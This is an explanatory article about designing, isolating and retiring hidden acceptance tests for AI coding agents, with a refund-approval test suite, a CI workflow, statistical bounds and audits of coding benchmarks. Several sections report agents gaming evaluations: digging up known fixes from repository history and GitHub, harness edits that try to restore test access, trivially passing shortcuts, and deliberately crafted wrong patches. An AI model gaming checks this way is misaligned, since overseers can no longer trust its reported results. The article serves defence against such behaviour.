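The shop's one-sentence task so far is to require a manager's approval for refunds over 500. That is enough to test a refund of exactly 500 and one just above it. It doesn't specify whether two refunds of 300 on one order need approval, or whether managers can approve refunds they requested. A developer could reasonably choose either answer to each question, so a held-out test on these points would fail the agent for guessing differently from the test's author.

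The owner has to decide these points first and put the answers in the task description, where the agent can read them:

1. Refunds over 500 need a manager's approval. Amounts can include cents.
2. The limit applies to the total refunded on an order, not to each refund.
3. Managers can't approve refunds that they requested.
4. Without a valid approval, `refund` raises `ApprovalRequired` and pays nothing. A refused approval isn't valid.
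5. A repeated `request_id` raises `DuplicateRefund` and pays nothing, as before.

The description also specifies the interface. `refund` takes `requested_by` and `approval` as new optional parameters, and `Approval` holds a manager's name and whether the manager granted the request. In the earlier pull request, the agent made up a parameter, `approved_by`, which someone writing a held-out test couldn't have predicted.

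```python
from decimal import Decimal
import pytest
from helpers import paid_order
from shop.refunds import Approval, ApprovalRequired, DuplicateRefund, refund

def test_exactly_500_needs_no_approval():       # clause 1
    order = paid_order(total=800)
    refund(order, amount=500, request_id="h1", requested_by="sam")
    assert order.balance == 300

def test_just_above_500_needs_approval():       # clauses 1 and 4
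    order = paid_order(total=800)
    with pytest.raises(ApprovalRequired):
        refund(order, amount=Decimal("500.01"), request_id="h2",
               requested_by="sam")
    assert order.balance == 800

def test_split_refund_needs_approval():         # clauses 2 and 4
    order = paid_order(total=800)
    refund(order, amount=300, request_id="h3", requested_by="sam")
    with pytest.raises(ApprovalRequired):
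        refund(order, amount=300, request_id="h4", requested_by="sam")
    assert order.balance == 500

def test_manager_cannot_approve_own_request():  # clauses 3 and 4
    order = paid_order(total=800)
    own = Approval(manager="mia", granted=True)
    with pytest.raises(ApprovalRequired):
        refund(order, amount=700, request_id="h5",
               requested_by="mia", approval=own)
    assert order.balance == 800

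def test_refused_approval_pays_nothing():       # clause 4
    order = paid_order(total=800)
    refused = Approval(manager="mia", granted=False)
    with pytest.raises(ApprovalRequired):
        refund(order, amount=700, request_id="h6",
               requested_by="sam", approval=refused)
    assert order.balance == 800

def test_duplicate_large_refund_pays_once():    # clause 5
    order = paid_order(total=1600)
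    granted = Approval(manager="mia", granted=True)
    refund(order, amount=700, request_id="h7",
           requested_by="sam", approval=granted)
    with pytest.raises(DuplicateRefund):
        refund(order, amount=700, request_id="h7",
               requested_by="sam", approval=granted)
    assert order.balance == 900
```

Each comment cites the clause that requires the result. Every test calls `refund` directly, as the rest of the shop's software does, and then checks the balance. This catches a function that pays the refund before raising the right error. The last order totals 1,600 so that its balance would cover a second refund. With a smaller order, the function might refuse the duplicate only because there was no money left to refund.

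The cases follow from mistakes that a programmer could plausibly make:

| Test | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | The code uses "500 or more" instead of "more than 500" |
| 500.01 | The code drops the cents before comparing |
| Split in two | The code checks each refund separately and ignores the total |
| Self-approval | The code accepts any manager's approval, whoever made the request |
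| Refused approval | The code checks that an approval exists but not that the manager granted it |
| Duplicate | The code for approved refunds skips the duplicate check |

The last test also requires an approved refund of 700 to go through, so a function that refuses every large refund would fail it.

The visible suite can cover the ordinary cases. Rehan's split keeps the basic test for each rule visible and holds out the variants, including values exactly at a refund threshold. In the shop, the owner updates the two existing large-refund tests, for 600 and 900, to pass an `Approval`. The agent can read them to see how the interface works, and the held-out tests use other amounts.

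Before relying on the six tests, the author should check that a correct program passes them and that wrong ones fail. SpecBench has a reference implementation for this purpose. For the refund rule, a rough version of the function takes perhaps 15 lines. The author can introduce the mistakes in the table one at a time and confirm that the matching test fails. Rehan automates a similar check by having a model write deliberately faulty versions, such as one that skips an authorisation step, and counting how many the visible tests catch.

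### What a clean result supports

If the agent's function passes all six tests, the reviewer knows that it handled those six situations correctly, and that it didn't pass because the agent had read the tests and fitted the code to them. The result isn't an estimate of how often the function will fail in use.

Such an estimate is possible under strict conditions. Suppose that the function fails in a share *p* of the cases it will meet, and that the team draws 30 of those cases independently and at random. The chance that all 30 pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. If *p* is 10%, this comes to about 4%, so 30 passes would be surprising. Setting the chance to 5% and solving gives

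*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

If 30 tests all pass, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Six passing tests, even if drawn at random, would only rule out rates above about 39%.

Test writers choose acceptance tests rather than drawing them at random, usually at the edges where mistakes are likely, so the results don't reflect how often those situations occur. The results also aren't independent, because one misunderstanding about approvals could make three of the refund tests fail at once. And a test writer can leave out a whole category of input without noticing. Claude's C Compiler passed more than 900 tests without a failure, which would put its failure rate below 0.4% by the formula. It then failed about 50 of SpecBench's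 299 held-out tests, mostly on a kind of input that the first suite didn't contain. It had also been developed against that first suite, so those passes weren't a fair sample even for valid programs.

The shop could also draw 30 random refunds from last year's records, have an owner decide what the new rule requires for each, and compare those decisions with what the function does. That would support a claim about ordinary refunds, but it wouldn't replace the chosen tests. If 3% of refunds are over 500, a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing none of them, and it would probably not include a manager approving their own request.

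## Running held-out tests without giving their contents away

The six refund tests stop being held out once the agent knows what they check. It could find the files, or it could get results detailed enough to adjust the code until the tests pass. To prevent this, the team has to store the tests where the agent can't reach them and limit what each run returns.

### Agents find answers left within reach

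In 2026, Poolside, a company that trains coding models, noticed that a model in training had improved its score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, without a similar rise on other benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain the jump in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. The benchmark's tasks are bugs that public projects have since fixed. The copies of the projects given to the agent still contained their later history, including the fixes, and the agent had searched it.

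After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the same projects on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, some turned to web archives and package registries, though not always successfully. Blocking GitHub was also awkward because the benchmark's own set-up and grading steps downloaded libraries from it. Telling agents not to copy existing solutions reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Poolside found similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

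Cursor's audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. Sealing the history and restricting internet access cut the model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Private code can leak in the same way. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran) describes a benchmark that the company Superconductor built from its own merged pull requests. Agents recovered the solutions through the repository's history, GitHub's command-line tool and the pull requests themselves.

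These agents found finished solutions, not tests, but a held-out test stored in the same places would be as easy to find. Three precautions follow:

- Never commit a held-out test to the repository where the agent works, even on another branch. Deleting the file later leaves it in the history.
- Keep the tests in a separate private repository that the agent's account can't read. If the agent runs on a developer's laptop, the developer's login there shouldn't be able to read it either.
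- Treat anything made from the tests as part of them, including logs, container images, cached files and bug reports that quote a failure. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, applies this rule to a music-recognition project, where processed files inherit the restrictions on the recordings they came from.

### Testing a copy of the finished work

The job should copy the agent's finished work before bringing in the tests, so that nothing from the tests ends up in the agent's environment.

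*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* compares pass rates when hidden tests are left in the agent's container and when they are kept out of it. In the first run, the researchers applied the tests inside the container and committed the result, so the tests were still there when the next request arrived. In the second, they took a snapshot of the work and graded a throwaway copy. For GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, pass rates were 4 to 5 percentage points higher in the first run. The leftover tests had protected old behaviour from accidental damage and revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

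For the shop, the held-out tests could go in a private repository called `refund-acceptance`, with this CI file:

```yaml
name: acceptance
on:
  workflow_dispatch:
    inputs:
      commit:
        required: true
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  refunds:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/create-github-app-token@v2
        id: app
        with:
          app-id: ${{ vars.APP_ID }}
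          private-key: ${{ secrets.APP_KEY }}
          owner: shop
          repositories: refunds
      - name: Fetch the agent's finished commit
        uses: actions/checkout@v5
        with:
          repository: shop/refunds
          ref: ${{ inputs.commit }}
          token: ${{ steps.app.outputs.token }}
          path: work
          persist-credentials: false
      - name: Fetch the held-out tests
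        uses: actions/checkout@v5
        with:
          path: heldout
          persist-credentials: false
      - name: Install the refund code without the tests
        run: docker build -t candidate -f heldout/Dockerfile work
      - name: Run the tests without a network
        id: tests
        run: |
          docker run --rm --network none \
            -e PYTEST_DISABLE_PLUGIN_AUTOLOAD=1 \
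            -v "$PWD/heldout/tests":/heldout:ro candidate \
            python -m pytest -p no:cacheprovider /heldout
      - name: Return one result
        if: always()
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ steps.app.outputs.token }}
          COMMIT: ${{ inputs.commit }}
          STATE: ${{ steps.tests.outcome == 'success' && 'success' || 'failure' }}
        run: |
          gh api "repos/shop/refunds/statuses/$COMMIT" \
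            -f context=acceptance -f state="$STATE"
```

The test owner starts the job by hand and enters the ID of the agent's last commit. If the agent could start the job, it could submit as often as it liked. GitHub attaches the result to that commit, so a later push needs a new run.

Installing the refund code requires internet access to download libraries and can run scripts that the agent wrote, so the job installs it in a container without the tests. The job adds the tests only when it restarts the container without network access, so code that reads them can't send them anywhere. The full log stays in the private repository, and GitHub discards the machine afterwards.

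The job posts its result through a GitHub App, an automated account with its own permissions. As with the protected tests, the ruleset for the base branch should require the `acceptance` check and name this app as its expected source.

The refund function could still interfere with the test tool during the protected run. If the software has a network interface, the team can avoid this by running the tests in a separate container that only sends requests to the one running the software. For a plain function like `refund`, the reviewer should check that the code doesn't refer to the test tool.

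The agent also needs limits while it is working. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games. The paper reports that early versions of the set-up exposed enough for the agent to identify the game and search the web for it. The researchers then put the agent in a container and allowed it to connect only to the services it needed to run. They call these measures "engineering controls, not a formal security proof" and warn that the agent might still edit its own configuration to turn web search back on.

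In *CoHARL* (2026), a model rewrites the harness, which is the code that runs an agent and decides what it sees. A harness could copy hidden tests into the agent's instructions, so the researchers check every proposed change. In one search, the check rejected all six proposals because they tried to restore access to the tests. These cases show why an agent shouldn't be able to edit the scripts and settings that run it, though six are too few to estimate how often such attempts occur.

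### What each kind of result reveals

An agent told only "failed" has to reread the specification to find its mistake. A full error message usually shows the agent what to fix, but also what to special-case. The table compares the options, assuming that the refund function checks each refund separately and so fails the split-refund test.

| What the agent receives | In the refund example | What it learns about the tests | Use for repair |
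|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Failed" | At least one test disagrees with the code | Low. The agent has to recheck every clause |
| A count | "5 of 6 passed" | Whether its latest edit helped | Some, over several runs |
| A list of numbered results | "Test 3 failed" | Which edits affect which test | More, over several runs |
| Test names | `test_split_refund_needs_approval` failed | The rule, and often the case | High |
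| Full messages | The second refund of 300 didn't raise `ApprovalRequired` | The inputs and the expected result | Highest, and enough to special-case the test |

The team could also return the number of the clause that failed. "Clause 2 failed" points the agent to a sentence it already has, without revealing the amounts or the sequence of refunds. This is probably the best choice after a first failure, because an agent told only "failed" might change parts that were already right.

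Sigil's *Dark Factory* documents a small tool that decides whether to merge agents' work. The tool stores held-out scenarios encrypted, decrypts them in a temporary environment, and returns numbered labels such as `step_1`, each with a pass or fail. The code that writes the feedback can't read the scenarios, so it can't quote them by accident. According to the documentation, the agent gets nothing it could use to reconstruct a scenario. That claim is too strong if the labels stay the same between runs, because an agent could change one thing at a time and see which step's result changes.

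Another design gives the agent detailed error messages from one set of tests and none from the other. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) splits each programming problem's test cases in half. The model sees error messages from the public half, cut to 2,000 characters, and a solution counts as correct only if it also passes the private half. A team can do the same with its visible and held-out tests, so the agent still has error messages to debug with.

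A person or model could also read the failure and give the agent a hint. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tested a related set-up, in which a teacher model that sometimes knew the answer taught another model. A third model judged that at most 5% of the teachers' responses leaked information that made the problem trivial. The researchers measured leaks only on mathematics and language puzzles. A hint about code can reveal a test without giving away the whole answer, so a team should count hints as feedback too.

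### Why repeated use wears a suite out

An agent that never sees the tests can still gradually fit its code to them by submitting a version, learning that it failed, changing something, and trying again. The final version passes partly because it suits these particular tests, and it may fail others.

People can also pass on information from held-out tests. Meiklejohn gives the example of someone who learns that a song recogniser confuses two titles, adds a feature to separate them, and runs the same evaluation again. The held-out recordings influenced the program even though they never entered the training data. In the shop, an owner who reads a failed test and rewords the task description lets the test influence the code in the same way.

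There is a limit on how misleading the results can become, if the team draws its *n* tests independently and at random from the situations the software will meet. Let ε be the difference between the pass rate on those tests and the pass rate over all the situations. (This is not the held-out gap.)

1. Take a program written without any information about the tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that its pass rate is off by more than ε to 2*e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>.
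2. Suppose the agent has received *b* bits of results in total, where one pass-or-fail answer is one bit. There are at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> different sequences of results it could have received. If its random choices are fixed in advance, each sequence leads to one final program, so there are at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible programs.
3. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2<sup>*b*</sup> × 2*e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup> = 2<sup>*b*+1</sup>*e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>.
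4. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the limit at 95% confidence:

ε = √( ln(2<sup>*b*+1</sup> / 0.05) / (2*n*) )

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) state the general form of this bound in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* and credit it to earlier work by Dwork and others.

If the final program passes every test, the same counting argument gives a tighter limit. Multiplying (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the earlier formula for the chance that all *n* tests pass, by the 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible programs and setting the result to 0.05 gives a limit on the failure rate of *p* = 1 − (0.05/2<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For 100 tests, the two limits are:

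| Results returned so far | Bits | Pass rate may be off by | Failure rate if all 100 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 points | Below 3% |
| Ten pass-or-fail answers | 10 | 23 points | Below 9.5% |
| Ten counts | 67 | 50 points | Below 39% |
| One full list of results | 100 | 60 points | Below 52% |

Numbered results count as a full list here, even if the labels don't show what each test checks. With three full lists, the first limit exceeds 100 points and no longer rules anything out. A single 2,000-character message can carry up to 14,000 bits.

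Adding tests reduces the error, but slowly. Keeping the error within 10 points takes about 185 tests if the agent gets no feedback, and about 530 if it has received ten one-bit answers. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a related calculation to choose the size of a test panel before the work starts, based on how many updates the panel may approve.

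Like the earlier formula, the bound applies to a random sample of refunds but not to the six acceptance tests. It also assumes that information reaches the agent only through the counted results. A single copied log file, or a test that the model saw in training, breaks that assumption.

In ordinary use, suites seem to wear out much more slowly than this worst case allows. Bertran and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus build machine-learning models for eight datasets. Some agents learned only whether each new model beat their best so far. On fresh data, these agents' models did as well as or slightly better than those of agents that saw the full scores. On the five datasets where the bound applied, the score used for selection was within 1.9 points of the score on fresh data.

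The results changed when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The main experiments, which did not include that instruction, used at least 5,000 validation examples and also gave the agents training data, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen with a small test suite.

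Reusing tests can also make the product worse. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had agents write programs that play a computer game and gave them a panel of game levels for checking their work. Partway through, they split each session into two copies, one with the old panel and one with a new panel. With Fable 5, the copy with new levels produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 points on a hidden exam, though three other pairs didn't finish. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Most of the Opus 5 programs were already near the maximum score, and Sonnet 5 sometimes didn't use the panel at all.

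### The reusable holdout

In 2015, several researchers looked for ways to answer many questions about the same held-out data without making it unreliable for later tests. They were working on problems in statistics and machine learning, where analysts test one model after another on one dataset.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the counting step in the bound above. If an analysis has a limited number of possible outputs, choosing the next step based on its output multiplies the chance of a misleading result by at most that number. Shorter answers are therefore safer, because they have fewer possible values.

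They also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that compares a model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst receives a score with random noise added. The number of questions the algorithm can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

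For code, a team would compare the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. It would report "consistent" if they were close, and a noisy held-out pass rate if they weren't. This could work for a large random sample of past refunds but not for six tests, because enough noise to hide any one result would also hide the overall pass rate.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. Its algorithm updates a team's score only when a new submission is better than the team's previous best. Bertran and colleagues used a stricter version that returns one bit and counted only the possible sequences of answers.

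The same counting gives a tighter limit on the error for a team that stops at the first pass. Ten one-bit answers allow 1,024 sequences, but only 11 are possible if the work ends as soon as a submission passes, because the agent passes on one of the ten attempts or on none. For 100 tests, this lowers the limit from about 23 points to about 17.

### StrongDM's scenarios

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a process that relies on held-out tests instead of code review at StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to computer systems. McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, writes that people on his team neither write nor review the code. Early on, agents passed narrow tests with shortcuts such as a function that always returns `true`. The team concluded that agents could too easily rewrite tests in the codebase or satisfy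 them trivially.

The team replaced them with scenarios, end-to-end user stories such as a new employee requesting access to a shared document. McCarthy says the team "often" stores the scenarios outside the codebase, so some may be within the agents' reach. A language model judges the results. The team's main measure is "satisfaction", the fraction of runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

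The scenarios run against replicas of outside services, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. According to McCarthy, this allows thousands of scenarios to run each hour without hitting usage limits or risking damage to a live service. He does not report defect rates, a comparison with reviewed code, or how often the judge is wrong.

Independent evidence is limited. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes an invited visit to the team in October 2025, three months after it formed. Willison saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the replicas and a group of simulated users running scenarios. His account confirms that the system existed, but not that the software it produced was reliable. Delinea (2026) announced in March that it had completed its acquisition of StrongDM, but did not mention the process.

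Willison compares the scenarios to an outside team of testers, which is fair if the agents don't learn much from the results. But he also says the agents ran the scenarios constantly as they built the software, and McCarthy describes agents working until the code converges. The scenarios therefore seem to guide the work as well as judge it, and neither writer says how much detail the agents receive after a failure. If they receive a lot, a high satisfaction score is weak evidence of how the software will behave in situations outside the scenarios.

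The judge also makes errors. Suppose that 80% of runs satisfy the user, and that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the good runs and wrongly accepts 30% of the bad ones. The reported satisfaction is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%, which is close to the true figure. If a bad change lowers the true figure to 60%, the reported one falls only to 69%, so a 20-point drop appears as a 13-point drop. Running more scenarios reduces random variation but doesn't correct this, because the judge's error rates stay the same.

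A team can estimate the judge's errors by having people label a sample of runs, including plenty of bad ones. In the example, the corrected figure is (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 80%.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) also objects that the models that write and judge the code may share blind spots. It adds that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. Sion and April's comparison of verifiers suggests that choosing a judge from another company may not help with shared blind spots.

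Judges can also reward work that only looks finished. An early pilot for *CoHARL* trained a small model on a mixture of test results and a judge's verdicts, and the model's rate of fabricated completion rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps. The pilot doesn't separate the judge's effect from that of the tests. *Judging judges*, from DataRobot, which sells AI software, reports that confident-sounding reasoning swayed a judge and skewed results by 10% to 20%.

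For the refund rule, a balance is either right or wrong, so an ordinary assertion is better than a model judge. A model judge is more useful for results that a fixed comparison can't check, such as whether a refusal message tells the customer what to do next.

### Retiring tests that the agent has learned about

A team should retire a held-out test as soon as the agent, or anyone who writes its instructions, learns what the test checks. Sometimes the team will do this deliberately, because a full failure message is the quickest way to get a defect fixed. The steps are:

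1. Record which test the team disclosed, when, and to which version of the code.
2. Move it into the protected tests, where it still catches the old mistake if it comes back.
3. Write a replacement from the same clause with different inputs. Check that a correct program passes it and that the code with the original mistake fails.
4. Run the replacement on the agent's next submission, not only the test that failed before.

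Suppose the owner shows the agent the split-refund test, in which two refunds of 300 need approval. The agent might fix the function by adding each refund to the previous one, which passes that test but ignores earlier refunds. A replacement with three refunds catches this:

```python
def test_three_part_refund_needs_approval():    # clauses 2 and 4
    order = paid_order(total=800)
    refund(order, amount=200, request_id="h8", requested_by="sam")
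    refund(order, amount=200, request_id="h9", requested_by="sam")
    with pytest.raises(ApprovalRequired):
        refund(order, amount=200, request_id="h10", requested_by="sam")
    assert order.balance == 400
```

Tests that return only pass or fail also need a limit on how many results the team returns. For a random sample, the limit comes from the bound. With 100 tests and an acceptable error of 20 points, the team can return six one-bit answers before it needs a new sample. Later refunds are a convenient source for that sample because their records didn't exist when the agent wrote the code. No formula sets the limit for a few hand-picked tests, but after three failed submissions it is reasonable for the owner to stop, find out what is wrong, and decide whether to disclose a test or clarify the task.

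According to Meiklejohn, a disclosed test loses its independence only for the program it influenced and later versions of that program. Starting a new branch or agent session doesn't restore its independence, because the code already reflects the result. The shop could still use the split-refund test as independent evidence about an unrelated program, such as a replacement refund system from another supplier. Meiklejohn also recommends keeping a small sealed set of tests for one final version. The shop could keep two or three that the owner runs only when the refund code is otherwise ready to merge.

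## What coding benchmarks show about hidden tests that are wrong

A held-out test can be wrong, like any other test. It can reject work that meets the requirement (a false rejection) or accept work that doesn't (a false acceptance). The shop can't tell from six tests on one function how often either happens. Coding benchmarks give a better idea, because many agents have attempted the same tasks against the same hidden tests, and researchers have since checked the verdicts.

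### How SWE-bench grades a change

For each issue in SWE-bench, the agent receives the description and the code as it was before the project fixed it, but not the tests that came with the fix. When the agent has finished, the benchmark puts the project's own tests in place and runs two groups of them. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls these groups Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the real fix, so they check the new behaviour.
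- Pass-to-pass tests pass on both, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if its tests accept every solution that follows the instructions and reject every other one.

SWE-bench Verified had more screening than most teams could manage. OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. The flaws described below remained after that review.

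### Correct work that hidden tests reject

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or description.

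In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were tied to one implementation. For example, one task was to make pylint, a code-checking tool, use type hints in the diagrams it draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that names this function differently fails before any test runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in the same function. The benchmark's description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

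The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a model often failed, where flawed tests are most likely. Even if all the problems that OpenAI didn't audit are sound, about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, have flawed tests. That is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

A model can pass an unfair test. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 used knowledge from its training that the Django web framework had added a parameter with that name in about that version. OpenAI found that every model it probed could reproduce some of the problem descriptions or fixes. A test that rejects correct code can therefore go unnoticed when models have memorized the answer.

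In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of all public tasks). A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

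The flaws were overly strict tests, tests that checked too little, misleading descriptions, and descriptions that left out something the tests required. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, not to define a standard that any solution could meet.

Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. This table groups the 480 tasks by their main defect:

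| Main defect | Tasks | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The grading script or environment could decide the result, whatever the code did | 247 | Correct work can fail |
| The tests needed behaviour, names or files that the description didn't state | 141 | Correct work can fail |
| The tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details | 34 | Mostly, wrong work can pass |
| The description gave away part of the tests or the solution | 22 | The task is too easy |
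| The description contradicted the tests | 15 | Correct work can fail |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

These numbers don't show that two thirds of the tasks gave wrong verdicts. For 223 of the tasks in the first row, the only specific repair was to grading files, such as the script that chooses which tests to run. Many repairs in the second row were short clarifications added in a final review.

A small omission in a task's instructions can cause a false rejection. One task asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the test expected `Sample`, but agents reported `Sample.app`, the name of its folder. No agent had solved the task before the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. All five systems the researchers compared solved it afterwards.

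As agents improve, a larger share of their failures comes from errors in the tests. Suppose hidden tests reject 10% of correct changes and 90% of wrong ones. If an agent gets 50 of 100 changes right, the tests reject 5 correct changes and 45 wrong ones, so a tenth of the failures are false. If it gets 95 right, they reject 9 or 10 correct changes and 4 or 5 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the failures are false.

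This may help explain a much lower figure from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed change for only one issue. The changes came from weaker models than today's, and the sample was small and not random. Unlike OpenAI, METR counted acceptable changes rather than flawed tests, and a flawed test can fail a change that is wrong anyway.

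### Wrong work that hidden tests accept

False acceptances are harder to find because nobody investigates a pass. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, examined 4,487 changes that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each one, an auditing agent compared the change with the task description and wrote tests for requirements it might violate. A new test could overturn a pass only if it met three conditions:

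1. It checks something the description requires. A second agent judges this without inferring requirements from the known good solution.
2. The known good solution passes it.
3. The change fails it.

The tests overturned 34.4% of the passes overall. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, which uses hand-written tests intended to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests.

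One DeepSWE task asked for a feature that assigns values to a list in reverse order. An agent's code gave the wrong values when reversing a list in place, because it read from the list while writing to it. The official tests missed this because they only used separate lists for reading and writing. In another task, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than an earlier one. An agent made the file smaller by cutting off the end of the compressed data, so no program could decompress it.

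The size of the problem is in dispute. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, also audited 1,344 passing changes on DeepSWE and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Of the 1,344, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the known good solution on a stated requirement, which is close to the rate that Yao and colleagues reported. But two models that screened those differences agreed that the change was wrong in only 47 cases, and a stricter model review confirmed 12.

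The two audits covered different models and versions of the benchmark. Rajan also left out some tasks already known to be flawed and calls the count a lower bound. But most of the gap between the two figures seems to come from deciding when a difference from the known good solution is a mistake. Models made that decision in both audits, so both figures are uncertain. Still, both audits found that passing changes often differ from the known solution in ways the tests don't check.

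Rajan also measured how easily a model trying to cheat could pass the tests with wrong code. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the real fix on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. Both models could see the fail-to-pass tests and part of the real fix, so these rates measure how easily wrong code can pass the tests, not how often agents submit such code. Some of the differences were on inputs that the issue doesn't mention.

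Tests can still accept wrong patches after a benchmark has been repaired. Rajan tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro V2 and succeeded on 23. One of these patches added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

Writing more tests in advance helps less than writing tests from audits of agents' changes. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues had an agent study each task and add tests before seeing any agent's work. Those tests caught only 13.4% of the changes that the individual audits had overturned. Auditing a few changes per task and running the resulting tests on all the others raised the share to 72.4%.

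That method also overturned many passes that the individual audits had accepted. Yao and colleagues report that the audits agreed with only about half of the method's rejections, mainly because descriptions were unclear. A test that exposes a mistake in one program may reject a reasonable choice in another.

To compare the tests with maintainers' judgment, METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 pull requests written by agents, without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

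Reviewers rejected some changes for poor style, which tests aren't meant to catch, so the rate of false acceptances isn't half. They rejected others that didn't solve the issue or broke other code. The agents, released between 2024 and late 2025, had no chance to respond to the reviews, which a human contributor would have had.

### Security fixes that stop the crash but fail the maintainers' tests

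Le, Shi and Xing of Northwestern University show in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) how much the verdict on a fix can depend on which hidden test is used. They collected 112 real bugs with security implications from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. They judged each fix with an input that triggers the bug, the project's existing tests, and the tests the maintainers added with their own fix.

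| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped 101 of the 112 crashes, but 33 of those fixes failed the maintainers' tests. The existing tests hardly distinguished between good and bad fixes.

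A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of numbers, shows what the new tests can add. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the program. Raising an error whenever either argument isn't text would stop the crash, but it would also reject calls that mix numbers and text, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP should convert the text to a number. The maintainers' fix still accepts these calls. Both fixes stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but only the maintainers' fix passes their new test.

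Some of the 33 rejected fixes may have been correct. The maintainers' tests came from pull requests, like the SWE-bench tests that OpenAI found too strict. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the maintainers' tests may be too narrow. They confirmed that the maintainers' own fix passes each test, but this doesn't show that a different correct fix would pass. They treat the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on the quality of the fixes.

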